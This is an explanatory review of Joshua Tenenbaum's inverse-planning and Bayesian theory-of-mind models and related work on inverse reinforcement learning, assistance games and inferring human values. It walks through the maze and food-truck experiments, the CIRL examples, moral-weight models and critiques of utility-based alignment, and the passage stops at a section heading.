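# Joshua Tenenbaum's theory-of-mind models and the inference of human values by AI

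## 2000 to 2017: inferring goals and beliefs from actions

Theory of mind, which psychologists also call mentalizing, is the ability to explain other people's actions by attributing beliefs, desires and goals to them. Someone who sees a neighbour walk to her car, stop, pat her pockets and go back indoors will usually conclude that she forgot her keys, even without seeing any keys or hearing them mentioned. The observer has to weigh this against other explanations, such as that she may have remembered leaving the oven on.

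Joshua Tenenbaum, a professor of computational cognitive science at MIT, studies how people draw such conclusions from so little evidence. According to the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence's profile *Joshua Tenenbaum*, he aims to reverse-engineer human intelligence and build machines that behave in human-like ways.

Tenenbaum, with his students and colleagues, has proposed that people understand one another by inverse planning. They assume that a person plans sensibly, then infer which goals or beliefs would have led to that person's actions. Computer scientists separately developed nearly the same mathematics, which they call inverse reinforcement learning. Some of them see it as a way to achieve value alignment, which means making a machine's objectives match those of the people it serves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds directly on inverse reinforcement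 learning with assistance games, in which a human and a machine share one objective that only the human knows.

The difference between a goal and a value matters for AI that is meant to infer human values. A goal is a state that someone is trying to bring about, such as being at the door. A value is a lasting standard by which they judge many goals and outcomes. The work up to 2017 deals with goals, beliefs, and preferences among lunch options.

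### Planning forwards

Inferring an agent's goals from its actions requires a model of how the agent plans. Both fields use the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a decision problem by its states, the actions open to the agent, the transitions (how likely each action is to lead to each next state) and the rewards or costs. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses golf as an example. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and shot, the transitions represent uncertainty about where the ball will land, and every shot has a cost of 1. The reward function assigns numbers to states or actions. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward in the long run.

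Real people do not always take the best action. The usual allowance for this is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × total cost of reaching the goal by way of that action)

The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the person's choices approach those of a perfect planner. Only the product of β and the cost enters the formula, so an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell a person with strong preferences who chooses unreliably from one with weak preferences who chooses reliably.

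### Recovering a reward function

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They thought a solution could help machines learn skills from an expert's example and help scientists find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Jordan Alexander illustrates the first use with driving in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). It is hard to specify how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign, but recordings of human drivers contain this information implicitly.

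For a finite set of states, Ng and Russell proved which reward functions fit a given policy. Write R for the list of rewards, one per state, P₁ for the transition probabilities under the expert's action, Pₐ for those under some other action a, I for the identity matrix, and γ for the factor that discounts later rewards. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a and in every state,

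(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the expert can expect from that state onwards. So the condition requires only that the expert's action leads to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, as do many other rewards, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. Among the rewards that fit, they chose one that gives the expert's action the widest margin over the next-best action, and they penalized large rewards so that most states get none. Linear programming finds such a reward efficiently. But the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer these tie-breaking rules to others. Ng and Russell also left open the case of an expert who makes mistakes.

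Later work measured how much of a person's reward function cannot be inferred from their behaviour. The most extreme case, described in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), is a constant reward. No single experiment can rule it out, because someone indifferent to every outcome could behave in any way, including like someone with a goal. Assuming Boltzmann rationality helps, because an indifferent person would then wander at random, so a straight walk is evidence against indifference. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even complete knowledge of a Boltzmann-rational policy, with β known, determines the reward only up to two kinds of change. The first, potential shaping, amounts to adding a bonus on entry to a state and subtracting it on exit. The second redistributes reward among the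 states an action might lead to, while keeping the action's average reward the same.

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) presented an algorithm that learns to perform about as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is enough for copying a driver on familiar roads. It is less useful for learning what the driver wants, because two reward functions that make the same route best today can make different routes best once a bridge closes.

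### Explaining the observer

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum describe action understanding as a kind of "inverse planning" or "inverse reinforcement learning", citing Ng and Russell for the second term. They wanted to explain how people interpret the actions they observe. Earlier models had assumed rational agents, but no one had compared the results with human judgments, and the 2009 paper set out to do so. An inverse planning model of human observers succeeds if it gives the answer they would give, whereas an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm succeeds if it finds a reward that accounts for the expert's behaviour.

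The idea behind it predates the mathematics. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that people explain one another's actions using a principle of rationality, expecting others to pursue their desires efficiently given what they believe. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues found that infants of six to twelve months already expect simple moving shapes to take an efficient path to a goal.

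Engineers and cognitive scientists have different aims, so they use different tools. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, observe that engineers often analyse large sets of expert trajectories and represent what they infer as weights on a list of features. Cognitive scientists assume more structure, such as a handful of discrete goals, because they want to explain how people conclude so much from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge. Bayesian methods suit that task, but they are also used outside cognitive science. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir published a Bayesian form of inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, with an exponential choice rule much like the one above.

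Bayes' rule prescribes how to revise the probability of a hypothesis in the light of evidence. Take the prior, which is its probability beforehand, multiply by the likelihood, which is how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and rescale the results so that they sum to one. That gives the posterior. For goals the rule reads:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

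The likelihood comes from solving the MDP for each goal and adding Boltzmann noise. The prior lists the goals that are possible in this environment, which excludes many of the explanations that Ng and Russell used tie-breaking to exclude. Constant reward, for example, is never inferred because the prior doesn't include it.

Suppose a person stands in a corridor with door A four steps to the left and door B four steps to the right. Each step costs 1, and the observer thinks the two goals are equally likely. Starting with a step left makes the total cost 4 if the goal is A (that step and three more) and 6 if it is B (that step and five back). Starting with a step right reverses these costs. At β = 1, a person going to A steps left with probability e⁻⁴/(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶), or 0.88, and a person going to B does so with probability 0.12. Because the priors are equal, the posterior probability of A after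 one step left is also 0.88. At β = 0.5, the same step is weaker evidence, and the posterior is 0.73. If A's prior had been only 0.1, the step would have raised its probability to 0.45 at β = 1.

Noise of this sort matters less as evidence accumulates. At β = 1, a second step left raises the probability of A to 0.98. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the person has mistaken each door for the other. After one step left at β = 1, the probability of A is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.73, about the same as when β was halved. But further steps left can never raise it above 0.80, because someone who wants B and has the doors confused walks left just as steadily as someone who wants A and knows where it is.

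### The maze experiments of 2009

The first tests assumed that the agent could see the whole environment and had no mistaken beliefs. In Experiment 1, sixteen participants watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The instructions described the dot as an alien heading for one of three marked goals. Goals A and B were in the right-hand corners, goal C moved between conditions, and a wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Across 99 stimuli, the animation stopped partway and participants rated how likely each goal was.

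Baker and colleagues compared three priors over goals. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal. In the second, the goal has a small probability of changing after any step. In the third, the agent can have a subgoal, a place it means to visit on the way. They compared these with a simple motion heuristic that favours whichever object the dot moved towards in its latest move. The table gives the correlation of each with the participants' average judgments, cross-validated to guard against overfitting.

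| Model | Experiment 1: the goal now | Experiment 2: the goal at an earlier point | Experiment 3: the next path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changeable goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1 the heuristic nearly tied with the best model. All four made similar predictions on most trials, since a dot that walks straight towards a letter suggests the same goal under any of them. They differed at the tenth and eleventh steps of the trials with a gap in the wall. When the dot had gone around the wall, its latest move at step ten suited A and B equally, so the heuristic rated them about equal. Participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot bound for B would have taken the shortcut through the gap. The changeable-goal model reproduced this because it uses the whole path.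 When the dot then turned plainly towards B at step eleven, participants immediately switched to B, as did the changeable-goal model. The fixed-goal model still favoured A because of the earlier steps. These few trials are better evidence for inverse planning than the figure of 0.97, which the heuristic almost matched using only the dot's latest move.

Experiment 2 used 95 stimuli and another 16 participants, who saw a longer path and then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. The fixed-goal and subgoal models must each give the same answer for every point on a path. Participants' answers varied from point to point, and both models' correlations with those answers fell below 0.6.

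In Experiment 3, 23 participants watched up to four paths by the same alien to the same goal, then judged whether it would take a direct route from a new starting point or one through a suspected subgoal. Participants came to expect the detour when paths from several starting points had all detoured through the same square, and they expected it more strongly when the detours were longer. This caution follows from Bayes' rule. A subgoal can explain any bend in a path, but it could be any of many squares, so each has a low prior probability, and one slight bend is not enough evidence to overcome it. The fixed-goal model fails because it always predicts the direct route.

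The changeable-goal model best matched people's judgments in the first two experiments, but the subgoal model did in the third. To explain this change, Baker and colleagues calculated which model made the displayed paths most probable, and in each experiment it was the same model that best matched people. Participants may therefore have picked the kind of goal that suited the paths they saw.

The variation in the fitted values of β is harder to dismiss. The paper fits β to participants' ratings, and the values for the winning models were 2.0, 0.5 and 5.0 in Experiments 1, 2 and 3. One explanation it offers for the low value is that the instructions for Experiment 2 described scientists as unsure how the aliens decide where to go, which may have led participants to assume a noisier agent. A tenfold range is large, given that halving β in the corridor example moved the posterior from 0.88 to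 0.73.

### Adding beliefs and percepts

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped the assumption that the agent sees everything. In its main example, a student leaves his office to look for lunch. There are three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers judged that he wanted Mexican most, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

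A model that ignores false beliefs cannot reach this answer. If the student knew all along which truck was behind the building, walking past the Korean truck to look at it and then coming back was wasted effort. The model has to treat the detour as noise and infer his preference from where he ended up. It therefore infers that Korean is his favourite, when it is his second choice, and learns nothing about Mexican. The swapped doors in the corridor pose the same difficulty, except that the student gets to look, and his turning back afterwards shows the observer which explanation is right.

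To represent this, the 2017 model uses a partially observable MDP, in which the agent does not know the true state and keeps a probability for each possible one. For a single step the observer's inference is:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The factors follow the order of events when read from right to left. The observer starts with a prior over what the agent believes and wants and what the world is like. The agent's percept is whatever is in his line of sight. He updates his belief by Bayes' rule and then acts, with Boltzmann noise, weighing the appeal of each truck against a small penalty for each step. The model is named Bayesian theory of mind, after the hypothesis that people understand others by approximate Bayesian inference over a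 model of how minds produce actions.

Experiment 1 varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path, and 16 participants rated the student's desire for each truck and his initial belief about the far spot. In Experiment 2, participants instead knew the agent's order of preference among three food carts and had to infer the carts' locations from the way he searched. Two of the carts might also be closed, which made 24 possible worlds. Each participant gave 114 judgments across 19 scenarios.

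Baker and colleagues ran three rivals alongside the full model. One assumes that the agent's beliefs are always true, one that walking costs nothing, and the third maps features of the motion straight onto the ratings. The correlations with average judgments were:

| Model | Desires (Experiment 1) | Beliefs (Experiment 1) | Cart locations (Experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
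| Beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| No cost of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion features | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving false beliefs out of the model lowers its correlation with ratings of desires from 0.91 to 0.72 (first column). This is more informative than its failure to predict ratings of false beliefs, which is expected. The cost of walking also matters for inferring desires, because if walking is free, a long walk around a building doesn't indicate how much the student hoped to find there. The motion features match the full model on beliefs, but only with ten fitted weights, and they required another 48 for Experiment 2, where they still did poorly.

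The figure of 0.91 for desires also deserves some caution. The scenarios fall into seven broad types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back, and participants' ratings of desire varied mainly between types. Within a type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to the desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). For beliefs, the predictions within a type were somewhat related to the ratings (a partial correlation of 0.28).

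### Agreement with observers

All these correlations compare a model's inferences with the average judgment of human observers, not with what the agent actually wanted. Baker and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 that observers' judgments could differ from the truth. They noted that people's mental models of physics are sometimes simpler than the world, and that the assumption of a rational actor might be a similar simplification. The 2017 study also excluded five of the 78 scenarios in its first experiment because they were inconsistent with a rational agent, so it provides little evidence about people who plan badly. Tenenbaum's group began studying such people in 2020.

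On some of the maze stimuli, participants and the model made the same mistake. The experimenters generated each path by first choosing the goal and then choosing whether the dot would go around the wall or through the gap, so some paths to B go around the wall even though the gap is open. Partway along such a path, participants thought B was unlikely. The changeable-goal model also rated B unlikely, and when the dot turned towards B, it treated the turn as a change of goal, although B had been the goal from the start. This shared error counts in the model's favour in the correlations with participants' judgments, but it would have sent an assistant to open door A when the goal was B.

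## 2016 to 2018: from inferring goals to learning values

An assistant that has inferred the wrong door could still recover if the person could correct it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not allow for this, because the machine acts only after it has finished observing, and the person behaves as though the machine were not there.

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, at Berkeley, proposed the assistance game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. They saw two flaws in letting a machine learn a reward function by watching a person and then pursue it, one of which is that the machine might adopt the person's desires as its own. A robot that watches its owner in the mornings might learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring her coffee. Their remedy is to give the robot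 one permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person is simply getting the task done. Someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare supplies are or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate. If she wanted the robot to learn, she would slow down and explain, and the robot would ask questions, but inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for either.

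### The assistance game

An assistance game is a Markov decision process with two players, a human and a robot. Both choose actions, and the next state depends on both choices. They receive the same reward, R(state, human's action, robot's action; θ), where the parameter θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ from the start, while the robot has only a prior over θ. At each step the players see the state and each other's actions, and the robot updates its probabilities for θ.

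The human teaches and the robot learns without any rule requiring it, because a robot with a better estimate of θ earns more reward for both of them. The robot also has to act before it is certain of θ, so it needs actions that do tolerably well under several values of θ or that lead the human to reveal more. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ. This turns the game into a partially observable MDP, the same kind of problem the student faces in the food-truck experiments. Such problems are still hard to solve, and larger working assistants, such as CLIPS and AssistanceZero, appeared only from 2024 onward.

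Their example of teaching involves office supplies. The human first makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, an expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. The robot infers that θ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 on her own items, but the robot infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

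The same calculation shows that the human does best to make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The expert would do this only when θ is exactly 0.5. So expert demonstration is not always the human's best strategy, even when the robot expects it. The robot's final move follows from another result in the paper, which shows that once the robot can learn nothing more, it does best to act as though θ equalled its posterior mean.

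A simulation on a grid gave the same result for 500 randomly drawn reward functions. An expert demonstrator headed for the most rewarding area and stayed there, which taught the robot little except where the maximum was. An instructive demonstrator gave up some reward to visit other good areas too, and the robot then chose better when it acted alone. The robot did best when it assumed the human was moderately reliable. If it assumed she acted randomly, it learned nothing. If it assumed she acted perfectly, many different reward functions predicted the same path, so she could not show it which one was hers.

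Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors concluded that designers should build machines that provably converge on the right purpose, rather than give them a fixed one. This idea is the core of the approach to alignment associated with Russell. It works only if θ can express what people want and the human plays her role in the game. The optimal strategies also assume that the two players can coordinate perfectly before the game starts, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic.

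### A human who teaches and a robot that expects it

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced the perfectly rational human with a model from cognitive science. They were also at Berkeley, not in Tenenbaum's group, but they cite Baker and Tenenbaum for the Boltzmann rule. They combined it with a model of how teachers choose examples for learners who know that they are being taught:

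P(human's action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the total reward the team can expect after that action, given θ and the robot's current beliefs. An action that informs the robot lets it help more effectively later, so the action has a higher Q and the human is more likely to choose it. The robot uses the formula for the human's choices as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. The problem is circular because how informative an action is depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends on how the human chooses. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task to find a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other.

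They tried this in a simulated kitchen. In one scenario the human wants soup, but the robot starts out believing she wants salad. On her second turn she waits. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe fails to work out what she wants. The robot in the assistance game sees the same wait and reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

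With four possible recipes, and a robot that began with no favourite, the team cooked the right meal this often:

| Simulated human | Inverse reinforcement learning | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching hardly helps at β = 1, where the human's choices are too noisy to convey much. The figures also favour the assistance game because the simulated human follows exactly the model that the robot assumes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a test with real people, who were more successful with an assistance-game robot than with one using inverse reinforcement learning, and broadly preferred it. Many described behaving similarly with both robots. One said that she picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast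 as possible. People apparently teach without being asked, and only the assistance-game robot could make use of that teaching.

Sometimes more than one pair of strategies is consistent. If a player can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object, pressing blue for red works as long as both players expect it. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on the obvious convention, and that robots will need to do the same.

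### Moral values as weights on other people's welfare

A recipe is a goal, and it tells the robot nothing about what the cook would want in another kitchen. An assistance game could in principle have a θ that stands for moral values, but someone has to say what such a θ would look like. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, offered one answer while studying how children learn to trade off different people's interests. In their utility calculus, one person's utility includes the utilities of others:

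utility = (1 − c) × own welfare + c × Σ αⱼ × welfare of person j

Here c sets how much other people count overall, and αⱼ sets how much person j counts. Nobody could learn a separate αⱼ for everyone they might meet, so the model builds αⱼ from six principles, each with its own weight: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards particular friends and neighbours) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative community). The weight on self determines c, and αⱼ is the sum of the weights on the principles that apply to person j, plus any special attachment to them.

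Suppose a woman puts a weight of 0.4 on self, 0.3 on kin, 0.15 on in-group and 0.05 on each of the others, so c is 0.6. She can give up 10 units of welfare to give somebody else 30, which lowers her utility by 0.4 × 10 = 4. Her brother counts as kin, in-group and a person, so his α is 0.5 and his gain adds 0.6 × 0.5 × 30 = 9 to her utility. She will probably help him. For a stranger outside her group, α is 0.05 and the gain adds only 0.9, so she probably won't help. These weights are values in the full sense because they apply to people she has never met and choices she has never faced.

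An observer infers the weights by inverse planning, with sets of weights in place of goals. The inference is hierarchical, because the observer assumes that each person's weights vary around a group average and estimates the average and the individual weights together. Learning about one person therefore improves the observer's first guess about the next. In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, a learner saw up to 2,000 decisions, most of them by her kin and her own group. She quickly inferred those people's values but remained very unsure about the other group's.

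Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues then ask how a learner sets her own weights, a process they call "value alignment". Here the term refers to a person revising her own moral values rather than to fitting a machine to human values. In external alignment, the learner moves her weights towards those of the people she values. A child attached only to a caregiver starts by adopting the caregiver's weights. These lead her to value other people, whose weights then influence hers. In internal alignment, the learner changes her weights to fit her feelings about particular people. Huckleberry Finn, for example, grows fond of Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and cares about him more than his moral principles allow. He can remove the inconsistency by giving more weight to principles that include Jim, which also include many other people.

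External alignment mostly averages the values already present in a society, so it cannot explain where new ones come from. In simulations that began with everyone favouring kin and in-group, a quarter of the people in each generation formed a new attachment. When these attachments were random, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When the chance of an attachment was proportional to how often two people met, the change took around ten. Without internal alignment, almost nothing changed. The simulations involved no human participants, so they show what the assumptions imply, not that moral change happens this way.

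The paper suggests that machines could learn values in the way it proposes people do, and that this would fit well with assistance games. But the two are in tension, because the robot in an assistance game serves the human's values without adopting them, whereas a learner under external alignment does adopt them. A machine that learned by external alignment would also pick up the prejudices of whoever it was attached to. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge this danger for human learners, who may acquire the biases of their group or follow a demagogue into caring about fewer people.

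### Inferring values from the Moral Machine

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2018) applied the approach to human decisions in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows people a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whether it should stay on course or swerve, given who would die in each case. By October 2017, the site had collected over 30 million responses from more than 3 million people.

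The model describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the characters spared are old, female or doctors. A respondent's values are her weights on these features. The utility of an outcome is the weighted sum, and the probability that she swerves is

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(utility of swerving − utility of staying)))

which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. Kim and colleagues kept the hierarchy, with individual weights varying around a group average, but dropped the recursion. The characters count according to what they are, not how they are related to the respondent.

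They drew samples of 4 to 128 people from 10,000 respondents who had each made 13 decisions. They fitted the hierarchical model to each person's first eight decisions and predicted the other five. Its accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew, because each additional respondent provided information about the group. A rival model that treated respondents as unrelated did not improve with a larger sample. Two others gave everyone the same weights, and the hierarchical model outperformed them partly because it allowed individuals to differ.

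Kim and colleagues also checked the model against response times, which they had not used to fit it. Across 22,451 judgments by 1,727 people in the United States, respondents took longer over dilemmas where the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50%. This is some evidence that the weights capture what made a dilemma hard.

This test is better in one respect than the maze experiments, which compared the model with other observers' guesses, because it uses choices made by the people whose values the model infers. But the five decisions the model predicts come from the same short session as the eight it learns from. A respondent who spares the doctor in a quiz about cars might not put doctors first in a hospital queue, and a standard that doesn't carry over between settings is hardly a value. Kim and colleagues also don't address how to combine many people's weights into one policy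 for a car.

Later work from Tenenbaum's group suggests that how much people value each other's welfare doesn't fully explain how they treat each other. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) added to inverse planning a penalty for discomfort that shrinks as a relationship becomes more intimate. The model's predictions had correlations of about 0.99 with participants' average judgments in six experiments with 1,554 people in the United States. The model treats intimacy as separate from concern for another's welfare, because coworkers can care a great deal about each other's success and still not want to bite from the same burrito.

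### Can a utility function represent a value?

All of these models represent what people care about as numbers that add up to a utility. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this misses much of what a value is. Tan Zhi-Xuan also builds inverse-planning models, so the criticism comes from inside the field. It also applies widely. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead.

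They argue that preferences are too limited a notion because they rank one option above another without giving the reason, and the reason determines how someone will judge an option she has never seen. Adding features to the utility function, as Kim and colleagues do, helps only partly. A program can read some features directly off a scenario, such as whether someone is old. But to judge whether an act was helpful, it must work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act furthered that goal.

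Another objection is that some values have no common measure. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank these options, yet not consider them equally good. An ordinary utility function cannot represent this because it assigns each option a number, so either one option ranks higher or the two are tied. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had already conceded the point in part. They measured all moral goods on a single scale, but noted that people may act as if there are several scales that cannot be converted into one another.

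Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite both moral models as a partial solution to the problem that people's preferences depend on one another. But they say the models provide no way to judge whether a preference deserves to be served. Some preferences come from oppressive norms, and a model like Kim's would learn how much weight a respondent gives to gender as readily as how much she gives to the number of lives.

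Their alternative is to align an AI system with norms suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, one that does not presume to know what the user wants, helps with hard choices without making them for her, and refuses to harm others. They see current practice as already close to this, because annotators who rate a chatbot's answers as helpful or harmless are applying a standard rather than reporting their own desires. However, the proposal is much less precise than an assistance game, and the content of the norms has yet to be negotiated.

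de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, agrees that a utility function hides people's reasons, but thinks that expected value can supply them. The problem he starts from is that people care about far more than their behaviour could ever reveal. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had occasion to run away from one. Others can predict this because they know that he values his health. So a machine could infer values from other values, as well as from actions.

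He uses "value" for anything a person wants, including things she wants only as a means. The value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference she expects it to make to other things she values. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is worth 15 to her, even if she places no intrinsic value on it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might infer from her getting the shot that vaccination is rewarding in itself. It would then predict that she'd want the shot even if it stopped working.

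The reverse inference, from the shot to Miriam's dislike of flu, is less secure because her employer might require the shot. Both inferences depend on what she believes about vaccines, so it is again hard to tell her beliefs from her desires. De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula but no experiment. He also leaves open what a machine should do for people who want to smoke only because they wrongly think it is harmless.

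A defender of utility models can accept much of this criticism. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that a single reward function is adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to weigh quality against cost. They also agree that even an assistant governed by norms has to learn what each user prefers, which is the purpose of inverse planning. A utility function is also compact, and it offers more guidance about a new choice than a bare list of preferences does. Some versions use several separate scores or a range instead of a single number, so they can leave two options unranked.

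The woman deciding whether to emigrate is a harder case. The assistance game assumes that she has a complete ranking for the robot to discover, and the defender could say that the robot is merely uncertain about θ, and so about which country she prefers. If she has no such ranking, more evidence will not reveal one, and a robot that can learn nothing more will act on the average θ and favour one of the countries. The defender can prevent this by adding a penalty for deciding on her behalf. The robot would then leave the choice to her, as a good assistant should, but only because its designer wrote that norm into the reward function.

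## From 2020: inferring goals from mistaken and failed plans

The robot in an assistance game uses a woman's actions to learn what she wants, so it depends on an assumption about how she makes mistakes. If she loses a game of chess, the robot should not conclude that she wanted to lose, but to avoid that conclusion it has to assume that people who want to win sometimes play badly.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can supply the needed assumption about how people make mistakes. Since 2020, researchers working on goal inference have tried to find a better assumption than random noise.

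### Separating preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann divide any explanation of behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all of the person's biases. Many pairs produce the same behaviour. The chess player may want to win but play badly. She may want nothing and have a planner that produces these moves whatever the reward. She may be perfectly rational and want to make exactly the moves she made. Or she may want to lose and have a planner that always works towards the opposite of what she wants.

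Even sensible behaviour can fit opposite reward functions. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and decides to call. Bob can beat her only with a pair of tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want the money and think, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens.

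Their proof assumes that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching her for longer cannot help. Any reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner. Whatever the machine does on her behalf, at least one of these reward functions makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

When many explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation generates the behaviour when it runs, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. The strange explanations consist of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so they are all close to this minimum. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few lines, so the true explanation and its reversed version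 are about equally simple.

They also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to state how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture. A critic could reply that the shortest program for a person's behaviour may work as she does, by running her planner on her reward function. The true explanation would then be among the simplest, and the strange ones would need extra code. But the size of this advantage would depend on the programming language, and nobody can compute the shortest program for a human being.

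Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these, since they often agree about what someone else wanted and where she went wrong.

### Why random noise is the wrong kind of error

Boltzmann rationality, one such assumption, treats every mistake as a separate slip whose probability depends only on how much worse the action is than the best one. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that this ignores how hard the best action is to find. They imagine someone in a maze who prefers an orange star to a blue one. She takes the orange star when the route to it is easy to see, but settles for the blue one in a second maze where the route to the orange star is just as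 long but harder to work out. The Boltzmann rule gives the same probabilities in both mazes because the routes are equally long.

To test the difference, they simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead in a maze. A model that inferred each agent's search depth along with its preferences correctly predicted the next move 44% of the time, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The first model had an advantage because the simulated agents followed its assumptions. On human data from chess and a colour-naming game, models of the same kind matched or outperformed Boltzmann models.

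Random noise also explains long detours poorly. In the corridor with two doors, someone with β = 1 steps away from her goal with probability 0.12. Ten such steps in a row have a probability of less than one in a billion, so an observer who attributes mistakes to noise would have to conclude that she wanted the other door, even though one short-sighted plan could explain all ten steps.

Irreversible mistakes are an even bigger problem. Suppose someone uses her only key on the wrong door and can never reach the gem she wants. If the gem is her goal, that action has a value of negative infinity, so the Boltzmann rule gives it a probability of zero for any β above 0. The observer then permanently rules out the true goal. Programs that discount later rewards give the action a low probability instead of zero, but they still underestimate how likely the true goal is.

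### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

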